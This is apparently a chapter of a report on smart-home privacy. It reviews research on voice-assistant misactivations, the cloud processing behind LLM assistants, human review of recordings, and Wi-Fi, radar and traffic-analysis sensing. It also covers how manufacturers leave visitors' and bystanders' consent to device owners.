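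The study's headline figure of up to 0.95 misactivations an hour comes from one speaker and one programme, a second-generation Echo Dot set to the wake word "Echo" during *Riverdale*. It is based on about ten misactivations in about 11 hours. Across all 12 series, the worst device, a speaker with Microsoft's Cortana, had 54 misactivations in 134 hours, or 0.4 an hour. Even that rate is on the high side, because it includes misactivations that happened in only one of the two playings.

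The median misactivation lasted up to four seconds, depending on the device, and on the worst device one in ten lasted ten seconds or more. Most did not recur when the researchers replayed the same scene, so an owner can't easily learn what to avoid. Some had an obvious cause, such as "pickle" being mistaken for "Echo", but many did not. Spanish dialogue, heavy accents and mumbling seemed to set the speakers off more often. If the same happens in real homes, people who speak English with a strong accent would have more of their conversation uploaded, although a test with television actors is only weak evidence for that.

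Schönherr and colleagues tested 11 smart speakers in a soundproof room with television, news, audiobooks and other recorded speech. They replayed each suspected trigger ten times, and two reviewers checked that nobody had said the wake word or a similar word such as "Alexander". The table gives their counts for the English-language devices over 312 hours of audio. It also separates out 24 hours of real dinner parties, with two hosts and two guests, which come closest to what a smart speaker picks up in an ordinary home.

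| Wake word | Accidental triggers in 312 hours | Hours of sound per trigger | Triggers in 24 hours of dinner parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cortana | 198 | 1.6 | 1 |
| Alexa | 100 | 3.1 | 1 |
| Computer | 80 | 3.9 | 3 |
| Amazon | 67 | 4.7 | 10 |
| Echo | 43 | 7.3 | 0 |
| OK Google / Hey Google | 23 | 13.6 | 7 |
| Hey Siri | 9 | 34.7 | 1 |

The ranking is quite different for the dinner parties. "Alexa" did badly overall but had only one trigger in a day of dinner conversation, while Google's assistant had seven, nearly a third of its total. The numbers are small, but they suggest that results from television don't fully apply to conversation.

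The amount of unintended speech that reaches a company in a year is easy to work out. With $m$ misactivations a day, each lasting $d$ seconds:

$$T = 365 \times m \times d$$

One ten-second misactivation a day adds up to about an hour a year, which is plausible for some homes and too high for others. If a television is on for four hours a day near a speaker that listens for "Alexa", the rate in the table gives about 1.3 triggers a day. Schönherr and colleagues found that the second check on the servers stopped roughly half of the triggers after one or two seconds, while the others could easily upload ten seconds or more. Counting ten seconds for each of the longer uploads, the total is around 45 minutes a year. The same calculation for Google's wake words gives about 10 minutes.

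An hour of audio a year is far from continuous surveillance, but nobody chooses which ten seconds the speaker sends. A clip might contain talk about dinner or someone mentioning a diagnosis.

Both measurement studies date from 2020. Manufacturers have updated their software many times since, and Microsoft has dropped Cortana, but *Not All Speech Is Intent* (Saraswat, Neelagiri and Yadav, 2026) still calls false wake-ups a "persistent challenge". The three Samsung researchers used 3,667 interactions with a commercial voice assistant, of which human labellers had marked 1,309 as unintended. That proportion depends on how they assembled the collection, so it is not a rate for real homes.

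A language model judged, from the transcript, the sound and the context, whether the user had meant to address the device. At a fairly cautious setting, it caught 25% of unintended activations. Adding a layer that learns from users' reactions, such as silence or "stop", raised this to 41%. These were hard cases, because each had already passed the wake word check. Without that layer, a less cautious setting caught 55%, but it also rejected 21% of genuine requests made in noise or other difficult conditions. Manufacturers would struggle to sell a speaker that ignored a fifth of requests from a noisy kitchen, so they have a commercial reason to tolerate unintended activations.

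### What language models changed

Older voice assistants handled one request at a time. Amazon's Alexa+ and Google's Gemini for Home use large language models and are meant to hold a conversation, in which repeating the wake word before every sentence would be tiresome. Google's Continued Conversation setting avoids this by keeping the microphone active for a few seconds after each reply, according to Thurrott's *Google Gemini for Home Now Offers Seamless Back-and-Forth Conversations*. Google says that once someone enables the setting, it works for everyone in the house, including guests.

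During those seconds the software has to distinguish requests from people talking to each other. Google says it has improved this "side-talk" detection but gives no figures in its announcement. *Selective Attention System (SAS)* (2026) cites two research systems with equal error rates of 5.2% and 6.5%. An equal error rate of 5.2% means that the software mistakes 5.2% of side talk for requests and 5.2% of requests for side talk. If people talk to each other in ten of these windows a day, that system would treat their talk as a request about once every two days. *Training Intelligent Voice Assistant Wakeup with Controllable Synthetic Conversations* (Sowański and Leszczyński, 2026) describes a model trained on 62.3 hours of artificial conversation to reason about whether a remark is a follow-up. Because the conversations were artificial, it is hard to know how well the model would work with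 a real family.

On 28 March 2025, Amazon removed a privacy setting called "Do Not Send Voice Recordings", which had let some Echo owners have the audio of their requests processed on the device. In an email to users, reported by KIRO 7, the company explained that it was expanding Alexa with generative AI features that "rely on the processing power of Amazon's secure cloud".

The change directly affected few people. The setting worked on only three Echo models, and only for US customers who used them in English, and SecurityWeek reports Amazon's figure that less than 0.03% of customers used it. Amazon moved those customers to a setting called "Don't save recordings", which sends audio to Amazon's servers and deletes it after processing, according to The Washington Times (2025). Jackson (2025), in *Do You Hear What I Hear?*, also links the change to the loss of Alexa's voice ID, its version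 of a voice profile.

The low usage figure is weaker evidence of indifference than it looks, because most Echo owners never had the option. On-device processing keeps audio from a misactivation in the house, whereas with "Don't save recordings" the audio goes to Amazon and the household relies on the company to delete it. Running speech recognition on the device is technically possible, and the section on technical safeguards discusses it further.

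A single decision now covers more as well. Google's *Get started with Gemini for Home features* states that one opt-in applies to every eligible device in the home, including devices added later, and that everyone in the home can use the features. An owner who opts in to get a better kitchen timer has therefore also opted in any eligible speaker she buys for the spare room next year.

### Who has heard the recordings, and how long companies keep them

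Speech recognition improves when people correct its mistakes, so companies had staff and contractors listen to samples of recordings and transcribe them. Press reports about this caused an uproar in the summer of 2019, partly because some recordings contained intimate moments. Many companies paused the work, according to Schönherr and colleagues. In *Covert Surveillance in Smart Devices*, a review of 171 papers, Shouli, Bobkova and Shrestha (2025) write that Amazon users had to opt out of human review. They rely on earlier research, so Amazon's current practice may differ.

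Human review makes misactivations worse because a reviewer may hear people who don't know they were recorded, such as a couple arguing in the next room. Someone who asks Alexa for the weather can at least guess that a person might check the transcript.

The main government case in the United States concerned children. In 2023 the Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department accused Amazon of keeping children's Alexa recordings indefinitely by default. They also accused it of failing to delete everything when parents asked, because it kept written transcripts after removing the audio. Amazon disputed the allegations but agreed to pay $25 million in civil penalties, a figure that *Everything you say to your Echo will be sent to Amazon* quotes from Ars Technica. The allegation about transcripts is probably the most useful part for other owners. A recording exists in several forms, and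 deleting the sound does little good if the words remain. (Whether a child can agree to any of this is a question for the section on how residents watch one another.)

Private lawsuits have dealt mainly with misactivations and who heard the resulting recordings. Apple agreed at the end of 2024 to pay $95 million to settle a class action over Siri, and Google agreed in January 2026 to pay $68 million over Google Assistant. Neither company admitted wrongdoing, and both settled before any court decided whether an accidental recording breaks the law. In the Alexa case, a federal judge in Seattle ruled in July 2025 that device owners could sue as a class.

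De Clark and colleagues' audit compared the three assistants as of autumn 2025. Three evaluators scored each assistant out of 14 for how easy its privacy settings were to use, and out of 20 for how well it met the ten principles of Canada's privacy law. Separately, a few people aged 18 to 24 tried tasks such as turning off the voice history.

| | Google Home | Alexa | Siri |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ease-of-use score (of 14) | 14 | 13 | 13 |
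| Privacy-law score (of 20) | 16 | 15 | 18 |
| Average time to switch off voice history | 95 seconds | 103 seconds | 140 seconds |

These scores are weak evidence for the trade-off between convenience and compliance that De Clark and colleagues see in them. Alexa came last on the legal checklist and tied for last on ease of use, whereas under a trade-off the least compliant assistant should be among the easiest to use. The assistants' ease-of-use scores also differ by at most one point. The researchers tested Siri on a laptop, so its results may not hold for Apple's speaker.

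De Clark and colleagues found that Amazon keeps voice recordings and transcripts indefinitely unless the user deletes them or sets up automatic deletion. Turning off Alexa's voice history can take up to 36 hours to take effect, which made the testers less confident that any single action would stop Amazon from keeping their recordings. The lights on Alexa, Google and Siri devices show when they are recording, but no similar signal shows when a company is keeping, sharing or deleting the recordings. The researchers also had trouble finding the voice history setting for Google and Siri, because it sits outside the assistant's own menu.

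### What people do about it

Many users mute or unplug a smart speaker instead of using its privacy settings. Alorini and colleagues gave 16 smart speaker users in Riyadh and Jeddah diaries, maps of their homes and imagined scenarios to respond to, and then interviewed them. About half had looked at their recording logs or changed settings, while the rest didn't know how or gave up. Muting the microphone and unplugging the speaker were both common, though one woman said, "I didn't trust the mute button."

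Others managed privacy by choosing where to put the speaker. Some kept it in a bedroom so that visitors couldn't use it or be overheard, although other participants thought a bedroom was the last place they would want a microphone. One man kept his speaker in his room without telling his family, and said he switched it off when someone came in. Another recalled a female visitor who was uneasy about a device with a camera, in a culture where modesty and family honour are very important. Alorini and colleagues present gender as central to privacy in Saudi homes, but only 3 of their 16 participants were women, so most of what they report about women's discomfort comes from men.

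Unplugging a speaker works for its owner, but a visitor who unplugged someone else's would be making a scene. Unplugging also stops making sense if the device is useful only when it hears everything.

### Agents that listen in

*Overhearing LLM Agents* (Zhu and Callison-Burch, 2025) proposes assistants that follow a conversation between people and offer help without being asked. If a family agrees over dinner to go on a weekend hike, for example, the agent looks up the weather and some trails. Smart speakers still depend on wake words, but Zhu and Callison-Burch consider them a promising platform because millions of homes already have one with the necessary microphone and internet connection. Some companies already sell wearable devices that record the day and produce a summary and a to-do list in the evening.

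Such an agent could run all the time, only during a set activity such as a meeting, or only when the user presses a button. With a button, it would need a rolling buffer of recent talk to identify what the user wanted help with. In an earlier experiment by Zhu and colleagues, an agent that waited for the user became active only a fifth as often as one that was always on. Waiting for the user reduces interruptions, but the agent still has to store conversation before anyone asks for help.

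Voice assistants sometimes activate by mistake, but a wake word still gives people in the room an understandable way to tell which speech is meant for the assistant. An always-active agent would remove that distinction. It would have no misactivations, because all speech would be intended input. If a friend said in the kitchen that she was leaving her husband, her words would reach the software by design.

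Zhu and Callison-Burch cite a 2019 survey in which fewer than half of respondents would have been comfortable with an always-listening device, and they warn that authorities could demand the recordings. They recommend removing personal details, encrypting stored data, offering to process speech on the device, and telling everyone present when it is recording. Removing personal details can conflict with the agent's purpose, because an agent arranging a family's hike needs to know who is coming and when.

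They list consent among the unsolved problems and suggest research into an agent that would process the speech of people who agree and leave out the rest. Present systems either record only if everyone agrees, which lets one guest switch the agent off for the household, or record by default and assume that people who object will stay away. To leave someone out, the software would have to know whose voice it was hearing, which means analysing the voice of the person who refused.

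## What motion sensors, radar and Wi-Fi reveal without pictures or sound

Sensors that detect people by heat or radio waves record no faces or speech, but a record of when somebody moved, and in which room, can reveal a good deal about that person. Sellers and researchers often present these sensors as a way round the problems with cameras and microphones. Comcast (2026), the American internet provider, says its Wi-Fi motion detection works "without recording video, capturing images or identifying individuals". *BFId* (Todt, Morsbach and Strufe, 2025) cites a dozen papers on recognising people from Wi-Fi signals that call the method privacy-preserving or something similar.

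### How each sensor detects a person

An infrared motion sensor, the kind that turns on a hall light, responds to the heat that bodies give off and sends out no signal of its own. A moulded plastic cover focuses heat from separate zones of the room onto a detector with two halves. When a warm body crosses from one zone to the next, one half warms before the other, and the sensor reports movement. It can't count people, and it misses someone who sits still.

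Millimetre-wave radar sends out a radio signal that rises in frequency. By the time an echo returns, the transmitter has moved on to a higher frequency, and the gap between the two gives the distance to whatever reflected the signal. Several antennas together give the direction. The radar also measures the echo's phase, meaning the point the wave has reached in its cycle. If a body moves by $\Delta d$, the phase shifts by:

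$$\Delta\phi = \frac{4\pi\,\Delta d}{\lambda}$$

Radar at 60 GHz has a wavelength of about 5 mm, so a chest that rises by 1 mm shifts the phase of the reflected signal by about 144 degrees, which is easy to measure. Radar can therefore detect a sleeping person and estimate how fast they are breathing. Depending on the software, the output may be "occupied", the positions of several people, or an alert that someone has fallen.

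Wi-Fi sensing uses signals that are already in the house. Bodies absorb and reflect radio waves, so a person walking between a router and a television changes what the television receives. Wi-Fi devices already measure such changes to correct errors, by comparing a known pattern with what arrived. Since the Wi-Fi 5 standard, many devices also send the router an unencrypted, compressed summary, called beamforming feedback, which helps it aim its signal at them. Todt and colleagues cite studies that used this feedback to count people, estimate breathing rates and recognise sign language. Fewer than 6% of Wi-Fi devices in use let software read the raw measurements, but more than half supported beamforming feedback by 2023. Anyone in range can record the feedback with an ordinary Wi-Fi card and no password.

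### Recognising people from Wi-Fi signals

Todt and colleagues at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology tested whether beamforming feedback could also show who was walking past. In November 2024 they recorded 197 people, mostly in their early twenties. Each person walked a set path there and back 20 times at a normal pace, then did more walks in which they wore a backpack, carried a bottle crate, went through a turnstile or walked faster. Four receivers picked up the Wi-Fi signal from different positions, one of them in the next room. A normal walk produced about 40 readings of 740 numbers each.

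Recordings from 161 people were usable. The researchers trained a neural network on 80% of the normal walks and had it identify the walker in the rest. It was right 99.5% of the time, compared with 0.6% for guessing. Accuracy stayed above 90% when they trained it on a fifth of the walks, and it was only slightly lower from the next room. The network could still recognise people who were carrying things or hurrying.

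The network's good results might have come from some difference between sessions other than the participants, such as the position of a chair. To check, the researchers tested it on recordings of the empty room made between participants. It linked these to the person before or after only 2.3% of the time, which is close to guessing.

The method links one recording of a person to another, but the name has to come from elsewhere, such as the phone the person usually carries. KIT (2025) warned that authoritarian states could use the method to watch protesters, and called for privacy safeguards in 802.11bf, the Wi-Fi sensing standard. The standards body ratified 802.11bf in 2025, and chipmakers including Qualcomm and MediaTek are building it into new Wi-Fi chips, according to The Next Web's *Comcast is turning tens of millions of routers into motion detectors*.

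### How far the laboratory result applies at home

The KIT participants walked alone, along one path, in a single session of up to an hour. The researchers asked them not to wear baggy clothes, skirts, dresses or heels, and generated heavy Wi-Fi traffic to get frequent readings. Thinning out the readings afterwards made little difference, so the traffic may matter less than the other conditions. The researchers did not test whether the network could still recognise people a month later or in a winter coat. The network could only choose among the 161 people it was trained on, so it would have matched a stranger to one of them.

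The biggest obstacle to home use is that the network works poorly when the receiver's position changes. When the researchers trained it on one receiver and tested it on another, accuracy fell below 5% in most cases. It only just passed 25% for two receivers mounted one above the other. Someone who moved the router to another shelf might therefore have to train the network again.

In other ways, recognition is easier at home. The system has perhaps four people to distinguish instead of 161, the router and television tend to stay put for years, and the owner can easily label the recordings. Telling residents apart in a hallway they use every day seems quite feasible, though recognising a guest from a visit last spring seems much harder. The KIT study didn't test either.

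Detecting that somebody is at home takes far less than recognising them, and internet providers already sell it.

### Motion detection from an internet provider

Comcast introduced its WiFi Motion feature in 2025. In August 2026 it added the feature to a free package for customers with recent routers, and The Next Web puts the number of routers in the tens of millions. The customer must switch it on and choose up to three fixed devices, such as a thermostat or a speaker. Movement in the roughly oval area between the router and one of these devices triggers an alert. The alert identifies the device but not the exact location of the movement, and the app keeps seven days of events, according to Comcast. At the highest sensitivity, a wave of the hand may trigger an alert.

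Comcast recommends lower sensitivity for people who share walls with neighbours, presumably because the system may pick up movement next door. It could then detect neighbours who can't see the device and probably don't know about it. A filter for small pets may also hide small children, because the system can't always tell them apart. The filter only affects alerts and the event history, and the live view still shows the movement.

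The software probably doesn't identify anyone, as the company says, but a parent who knows that only one teenager is home can still work out whose movements the app is reporting.

Comcast also says it doesn't monitor the motion data. However, its terms allow it to disclose information from the feature "to third parties without further notice to you" in connection with a law enforcement investigation or proceeding, a dispute to which Comcast is a party, or a court order or subpoena. The clause applies "subject to applicable law". Because it lists court orders separately, it seems to let Comcast give data to investigators without one. The clause was still on the support page in September 2026, when Schneier on Security's *Wireless Routers as Motion Detectors* (2026) drew attention to it. Unlike the customer, a lodger has no chance to read the terms before the feature is turned on.

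### What encrypted traffic gives away

Someone with no access to the app or the footage can learn a lot from a camera's internet traffic. Encryption hides the contents of a message but usually not when a device sends it or how large it is. A camera that uploads only when something moves sends little while the house is quiet and much more when somebody comes in. Many cameras also compress video in a way that uses more data for a busy scene than for a still one.

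*Spying on the Smart Home* (2017) showed that network traffic from a Nest indoor camera revealed when the camera had detected motion and when somebody was watching the feed. Traffic from a bedside sleep monitor revealed when its user slept. *Keeping the Smart Home Private with Smart(er) IoT Traffic Shaping* (2018), by Apthorpe, Huang and colleagues, pointed out that an internet provider is well placed to make such observations.

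Li, Li and colleagues, in *Your Privilege Gives Your Privacy Away*, looked for daily patterns in a week of logs from about 211,000 users of a Chinese camera service in April 2018, without access to the video. About 17% of the subscribers whose cameras uploaded clips when they detected motion had routines regular enough to count as strongly predictable. For subscribers with uploads on all seven days, the researchers used the first four days to predict the hours in which the camera would upload over the next three, with an accuracy of up to about 75%.

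About 60% of the uploaded video was never watched. Uploading even an unwatched clip could show someone observing the traffic that the family gets home at six. The figures are old, and some of the cameras were probably in shops, but a camera that uploads when it detects motion can still reveal such routines unless its maker disguises the traffic.

A more recent experiment used cheap equipment and basic technical skills. Roszeitis, Burgiel and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy Networks, Nosy Neighbors*, recorded wireless traffic in a five-room flat for three weeks, with the residents' consent and without decrypting anything. From the timing and volume of the traffic alone, they could tell when the resident worked at a laptop, when the resident switched to television in the evening, and on which weekday mornings the flat was empty. They noticed two overnight guests because two unfamiliar phones appeared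 on the network, and they could tell when the guests slept.

The study covered one flat, with receivers in the living room standing in for a neighbour's home, so a real neighbour would get a weaker signal. Most of the information came from phones and laptops, and much less from smart devices. The researchers also recorded signals while the devices were being installed, when some sent their names unencrypted. But a neighbour could make similar recordings for months without anyone noticing.

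### What a week of timestamps suggests

Combining a few simple sensors can reveal more than any of them does alone. Suppose a man lives alone in a flat where his sister has installed infrared sensors in the bedroom and bathroom and a sensor that logs each time the front door opens. She controls the account, so he is a bystander in his own home. In this invented week she sees only times:

| When | Front door | Bedroom | Bathroom | Likely explanation | Another possibility |
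|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday and Tuesday | 08:10, 18:05 | Still from 23:10 to 06:50 | 22:55, 06:55 | Workdays and a normal night's sleep | He lay awake without moving |
| Wednesday night and Thursday | Not opened on Thursday | Movement on and off all night | Seven visits between 01:00 and 05:00 | Illness | A new medicine, and a day working from home |
| Friday night | 18:05, 20:30 | Movement until 01:15 | Movement at the same moments as in the bedroom | An overnight guest | A cat |
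| Saturday and Sunday | Saturday 10:20 and 16:00, Sunday 21:30 | Nothing from Saturday 16:00 to Sunday 21:30 | Nothing in the same period | The guest left, then he spent a night away | The system lost its connection |

The door sensor changes the meaning of the other two. If the bedroom and bathroom go quiet just after the door opens, he has probably gone out. If they go quiet after a movement in the bathroom and the door hasn't opened, he may be lying on the floor. (Families install such sensors for older relatives partly for this reason.)

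A rough calculation shows how much the combination adds. Suppose he is ill on one night in 60. When he is ill, there is a 50% chance that he will visit the bathroom at least five times, against 1% on other nights. He stays in the next day 70% of the time when ill and 5% otherwise. The bathroom visits alone give odds of about 0.85 to 1 that he was ill, or a 46% chance. Adding the door gives:

$$\frac{1}{59}\times\frac{0.5}{0.01}\times\frac{0.7}{0.05}\approx 11.9$$

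Odds of 11.9 to 1 are a 92% chance. The figures are made up, and the calculation assumes that only illness links the two signs, although a day off after a late party could also produce both. Still, a second sensor can help nearly settle a question that one sensor leaves open.

Without calculating anything, his sister would probably see that he had slept badly and spent the day indoors, and ring to ask how he was. He might welcome the call, but she might also ask who stayed over on Friday.

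### Agreeing to inferences nobody has explained

The man may have agreed to the sensors because his sister told him they would control the lights and heating. But he never learned that the same log could show when he was ill or had company, so he didn't give informed consent to those inferences. His guest didn't agree to anything and may not have noticed the small white sensor in the corner.

A longer consent form wouldn't completely solve this, because even experts can't list everything software might one day infer from a recording. The KIT researchers told participants in writing that they would record biometric data, and 181 of the 197 agreed to share their recordings with other scientists. The researchers still decided not to publish the data openly, partly because the data might allow inferences nobody yet knows about.

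Medical research has the same difficulty when people donate samples for future studies that nobody can describe yet. Many ethicists accept this, but those studies normally need an ethics committee's approval, as the KIT recordings did, and no committee reviews what a sister does with a motion log. At home, a more practical approach is to agree on what the data is for and how long it will be kept. A guest can understand a promise like "It turns on the light and keeps no record" without knowing any statistics.

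Neighbours have always drawn conclusions from lit windows and parked cars, but people know their windows are visible and can close the curtains. Todt and colleagues describe Wi-Fi sensing as an "inverse panopticon", in which people behave as though nobody is watching while somebody tracks them.

### Why they may still be better than a camera

Sensors without cameras expose less than cameras do. A stranger who obtained the man's log would learn that someone had a bad night, while a week of bathroom video would show him naked and ill, and the stranger could post a clip in which anyone would recognise him. Tyler Lacoma, a CNET reporter cited by The Next Web, argues that presence sensing can protect privacy better than a camera.

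| | Indoor camera | Infrared sensor | Radar | Wi-Fi sensing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shows who is there | Yes | Only by inference | Usually only by inference | Only by inference in Comcast's product; directly in the KIT laboratory |
| Detects someone keeping still | Yes | No | Yes | Depends on the system |
| Reaches past the room's walls | No | No | Sometimes, if they are thin | Yes |
| Visible to a visitor | Usually | Usually | Not if it is inside another device | No, it looks like an ordinary router |

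For a bathroom or bedroom, where someone might need help after a fall, radar that sends an alert and keeps no history seems clearly better than a camera. If the purpose is only to turn on a light, an infrared sensor without a log is better still. Wi-Fi sensing is less private because it can reach into several rooms and perhaps the flat next door, and a visitor cannot see that it is on.

The privacy advantage also depends on what the sensor replaces. A radar sensor in a bathroom is more private than a camera, but few people would have put a camera there. If the alternative was no sensor, the household now has a record of a room that previously had none.

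## Whose consent is asked, and why the owner's agreement does not cover everyone

Unlike the man whose sister put motion sensors in his flat, many people recorded by home devices don't know the devices are there, because manufacturers ask only the owner to agree.

The owner creates an account, accepts a privacy policy, and may switch on extra features such as face recognition. The company then reminds her that other people may also have to agree, but leaves it to her to get their consent.

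### How the owner agrees

The study of Chinese smart home apps by He and colleagues gives the most detailed account of the sign-up stage. The researchers searched Apple's mainland China app store in January 2025 and kept 49 apps after dropping those that were out of date, had few ratings or came from foreign companies. Of these, 36 could operate cameras and 27 could operate door locks. Two of the researchers then went through every app's screens as a first-time user would.

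All 49 apps required the user to accept the whole privacy policy before going further, usually by ticking a box. The policies averaged 15,623 characters, which He and colleagues estimate would take 52 to 71 minutes to read. The longest would take around two hours at the same speeds. Every company reserved the right to change its policy, and most treated continued use as acceptance of the new version. In 47 of the 49 policies, companies promised to notify users of significant changes, but only six policies explained what counted as significant.

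A ticked box shows that the owner wanted to use the device, but it is poor evidence that she was informed or understood the terms. She could refuse only by doing without something she had already paid for. Nobody checks whether she is competent to decide, though it is fair to assume that most buyers are.

The switch for an individual feature works better. Ring's face recognition is off until the owner turns it on, the company tells her at that point that it uses biometric data (here, measurements of the face), and the doorbell still works if she declines. In the United States, according to Ring's *Familiar Faces* help page, the main switch turns the feature on for all current and future eligible devices, although the owner can then exclude individual ones. In the UK she has to enable it for each new device. The British arrangement seems closer to informed agreement, since an owner who wants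 face recognition at the front door may not have thought about the camera she will put in the playroom next year.

With either version, the owner can give reasonably good consent to the scanning of her own face, but her consent does not cover other people. On its American page, Ring advises her to notify the people she chooses to save, and warns that some laws require explicit consent from visitors before she turns the feature on. Google warns Nest owners that they might need consent to identify visitors. In the UK, Ring goes further, stating that visitors can withdraw their consent at any time, after which the owner must remove their profile without delay.

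Neither Google nor Ring describes any check that the owner has asked anyone for permission. UNC Law's *Your AI Doorbell Knows Who's at the Door Before You Do*, an older post on a law journal's blog, made this complaint about Google and added that it is impractical to expect an owner to get permission from everyone who frequently comes to the door. Ring advises owners to notify the people "you choose to save", but its camera also stores the faces of people the owner hasn't chosen to save, under the heading "New Faces".

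Even a conscientious owner would struggle to inform a visitor properly, because she would have to explain that Ring turns his face into a template, keeps the template on its own servers and can search for him in old footage. Few owners know this much about their doorbells, and those who accepted the policy without reading it can't explain it to anyone else. A visitor's consent will therefore usually be less informed than the owner's.

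### Bystanders in the privacy policies

*Interdependent Privacy in Smart Homes* shows how common it is for manufacturers to hand this job to the owner. Its three authors collected policies from about 100 brands and read 20 of them closely, choosing major makers of video doorbells and cameras that sell in both the United States and the European Union. They scored each on six points. On four of them, which covered what the company collects, the customer's control over recordings, storage and sharing, and legal compliance, every brand got full marks. The two points about bystanders produced quite different results:

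| | Yes | Partly | No |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acknowledges that the device may record people who don't use it | 11 | 5 | 4 |
| Gives those people a practical way to find out or object | 0 | 8 | 12 |

According to the accompanying text, only a minority of brands mention bystanders, but the table lists 11 out of 20, or 16 including partial cases. An earlier survey, *Exploring the Privacy Concerns of Bystanders in Smart Homes* (Alshehri, Spielman and colleagues, 2022), found that only 2 out of 17 manufacturers mentioned bystanders in their policies. The samples and scoring methods differ, so the apparent increase may not be a real trend. If it is, companies have become more willing to mention bystanders without giving them much they can use.

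Ten of the 20 brands use wording that makes the owner responsible for other people's privacy, and five of those refer specifically to guests or visitors. The relevant passage in Google's Nest policy begins "You (not Nest) are responsible". Netatmo requires owners to inform their visitors about how the cameras work. EZVIZ has its customers guarantee that anyone whose information they submit has approved, so the company relies on the customer's word for a visitor's consent. Four brands, including Amazon's Blink, don't acknowledge bystanders at all, although the policy of Ring, which Amazon also owns, does.

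The 49 Chinese apps also made no provision for visitors or passers-by, either in the policy or on screen, and none let bystanders delete their own data. In 19 of them, the account holder could share data or control with other members of the household. All 49 policies stated that the app collected biometric information, such as faces, but none explained how the company would handle a visitor's. He and colleagues found the omission whatever kind of device the app controlled.

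The doorbell study covers only English-language policies from large brands, and He and colleagues saw only what an iPhone user sees, so a company could be protecting visitors' data in ways it doesn't mention. But a protection that visitors can't find out about doesn't help them consent. Better-written policies wouldn't help much on their own either, because a courier has no reason to look up a doorbell's privacy policy before pressing it.

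### Nine people at one dinner

An invented dinner party shows how differently this system treats the people it records. An American owner has a Ring doorbell with face recognition switched on and a smart speaker in the kitchen. She lives with her partner and their six-year-old daughter, and has invited four guests to dinner. During the evening, a courier delivers the dessert and a neighbour walks her dog past, six metres from the door. The table applies Ring's current US rules to this example.

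| Person | Who told them about face recognition? | Could they refuse? | What remains afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | Ring, in the app | Yes | Her named face profile, clips and voice requests |
| Partner | The owner, when the doorbell arrived | Only by persuading the owner | A named face profile and clips |
| Daughter | Nobody, in terms she could follow | No, her parents decided | A named face profile and clips |
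| Friend who visits monthly | The owner, some time after naming her | She could have asked for deletion | A named face profile and clips |
| Friend's new boyfriend | Nobody | No | An unnamed face profile for 30 days, and clips |
| Guest who dislikes smart speakers | Nobody | She got the speaker unplugged, but the doorbell had already scanned her | An unnamed face profile for 30 days, and clips |
| Guest who hears about the doorbell over dessert | The owner, too late | Only by asking for deletion | Clips, unless the owner deletes those too |
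| Courier | Nobody, though he could see the doorbell | Only by not making the delivery | An unnamed face profile, which lasts longer if he returns within 30 days, and a clip |
| Neighbour | Nobody | Only by taking another route | A clip, but no face profile, because she was out of range |

Ring asked one of the nine. The owner's partner and daughter raise separate problems of power and competence, which the next section covers.

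The doorbell scanned the four guests' faces while they stood on the step, before anyone could have told them about it. To ask for their consent properly, the owner would have to mention the scanning in the invitation and offer to switch recognition off for the evening, which Ring lets owners do for a single device. This would be unusual in a dinner invitation, but it would give her guests a real choice.

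It would do nothing for the courier or the neighbour, whom she hasn't invited. She could put a sign by the door, but the courier would already be within range when he read it, and he couldn't refuse without failing to do his job. *Just in Time for Holiday Deliveries* (2025), from Sen. Markey's office, argues that the feature poses the greatest privacy threat to delivery drivers, including Amazon's own.

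When a guest has his profile deleted, his refusal lasts only until his next visit. Ring warns that the camera can still detect him after deletion and will add him to the library again as a New Face. A list of people for the camera to ignore wouldn't solve this, because the software could recognize him only by keeping a template of his face.

### What bystanders want, and why they seldom ask for it

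Few people who are uneasy about somebody else's device seem to raise it with the owner. Cobb, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2021) held five focus groups with 21 people for *I would have to evaluate their objections*, then surveyed 386 American adults who matched the population in age, gender and race. Of those surveyed, 91% had come across a smart device that somebody else controlled, most often at a friend's or relative's home.

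The researchers asked participants to imagine that such a device made them uncomfortable, and to rate what a solution should offer. Three features were each very important to 73%: knowing what data the device would collect, knowing when it was collecting, and having a chance to avoid it. Knowing that a device was present was very important to 70%. A sticker reading "smile, you're on camera" tells people only that a device is present.

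In answer to an optional question about what they had done to feel more comfortable, 54 people said they had unplugged, muted or covered a device, and 30 had changed their own behaviour, for instance by moving a conversation elsewhere or cutting a visit short. Only six had talked to the owner about it. Many people left the question blank, so these numbers aren't rates, but they do suggest a difference between places. Thirty-three people described unplugging or covering something in their own home, and six at the home of a friend or relative.

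One reason is that most people don't mind. Respondents rated four kinds of device in five settings, and only 20% of their ratings were negative. One focus group member was pleased that his neighbour's camera had been pointing at his yard, because it had identified a bicycle thief. People who had encountered a device in a given setting also rated it more favourably than people who only imagined it there. They may have got used to it, or those who hated the idea may have stayed away.

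Other people do mind but keep quiet. One respondent wrote of visits to friends and family that "it is not for me to decide what they use or how". A focus group member worried that voicing a privacy concern makes a person look suspicious. Another, a former delivery driver, recalled customers asking him to turn his head so that the camera could see his face. This left him feeling "kind of creeped out", but he was in no position to argue with customers.

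Another, simpler problem is that people don't notice the devices or don't know what they do. In one focus group, a participant described sensors all around a house but could not say what they were for.

### Why people close to the owner worry less

Earlier research found that relatives and friends tend to worry less than people who barely know the owner. In *Privacy perceptions and designs of bystanders in smart homes*, Yao, Basdeo and colleagues ran focus groups on three scenarios, one of them a temporary stay. According to Cobb and colleagues' summary, what people found acceptable depended on how useful the device was, on trust and social relationships, and on how long they were staying. In Cobb and colleagues' own survey, people were concerned in 33% of ratings of devices in short-term rentals, compared with 17% for devices in their own homes.

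The same respondents were even more relaxed about devices in a neighbour's house than in their own, so closeness doesn't fully explain their attitudes. They may have been thinking of how little time they spend at a neighbour's.

A friend's lack of worry is not consent. She trusts the owner, probably with good reason, but her trust doesn't extend to the company that stores the recording, which she may know nothing about.

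Cobb and colleagues then asked everyone whether, as the owner, they would turn a device off or move it if they learned that it made someone uncomfortable.

| Who is uncomfortable | Yes | It depends | No |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone they live with | 76% | 9% | 15% |
| A visiting friend or relative | 65% | 9% | 26% |
| Someone working at their home | 36% | 12% | 52% |
| A neighbour | 29% | 16% | 55% |

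Together with the earlier research, this shows that the people with the weakest ties to the owner tend to be the most uneasy, yet owners are the least willing to accommodate them. Owners who liked smart devices more were also less willing to accommodate anyone.

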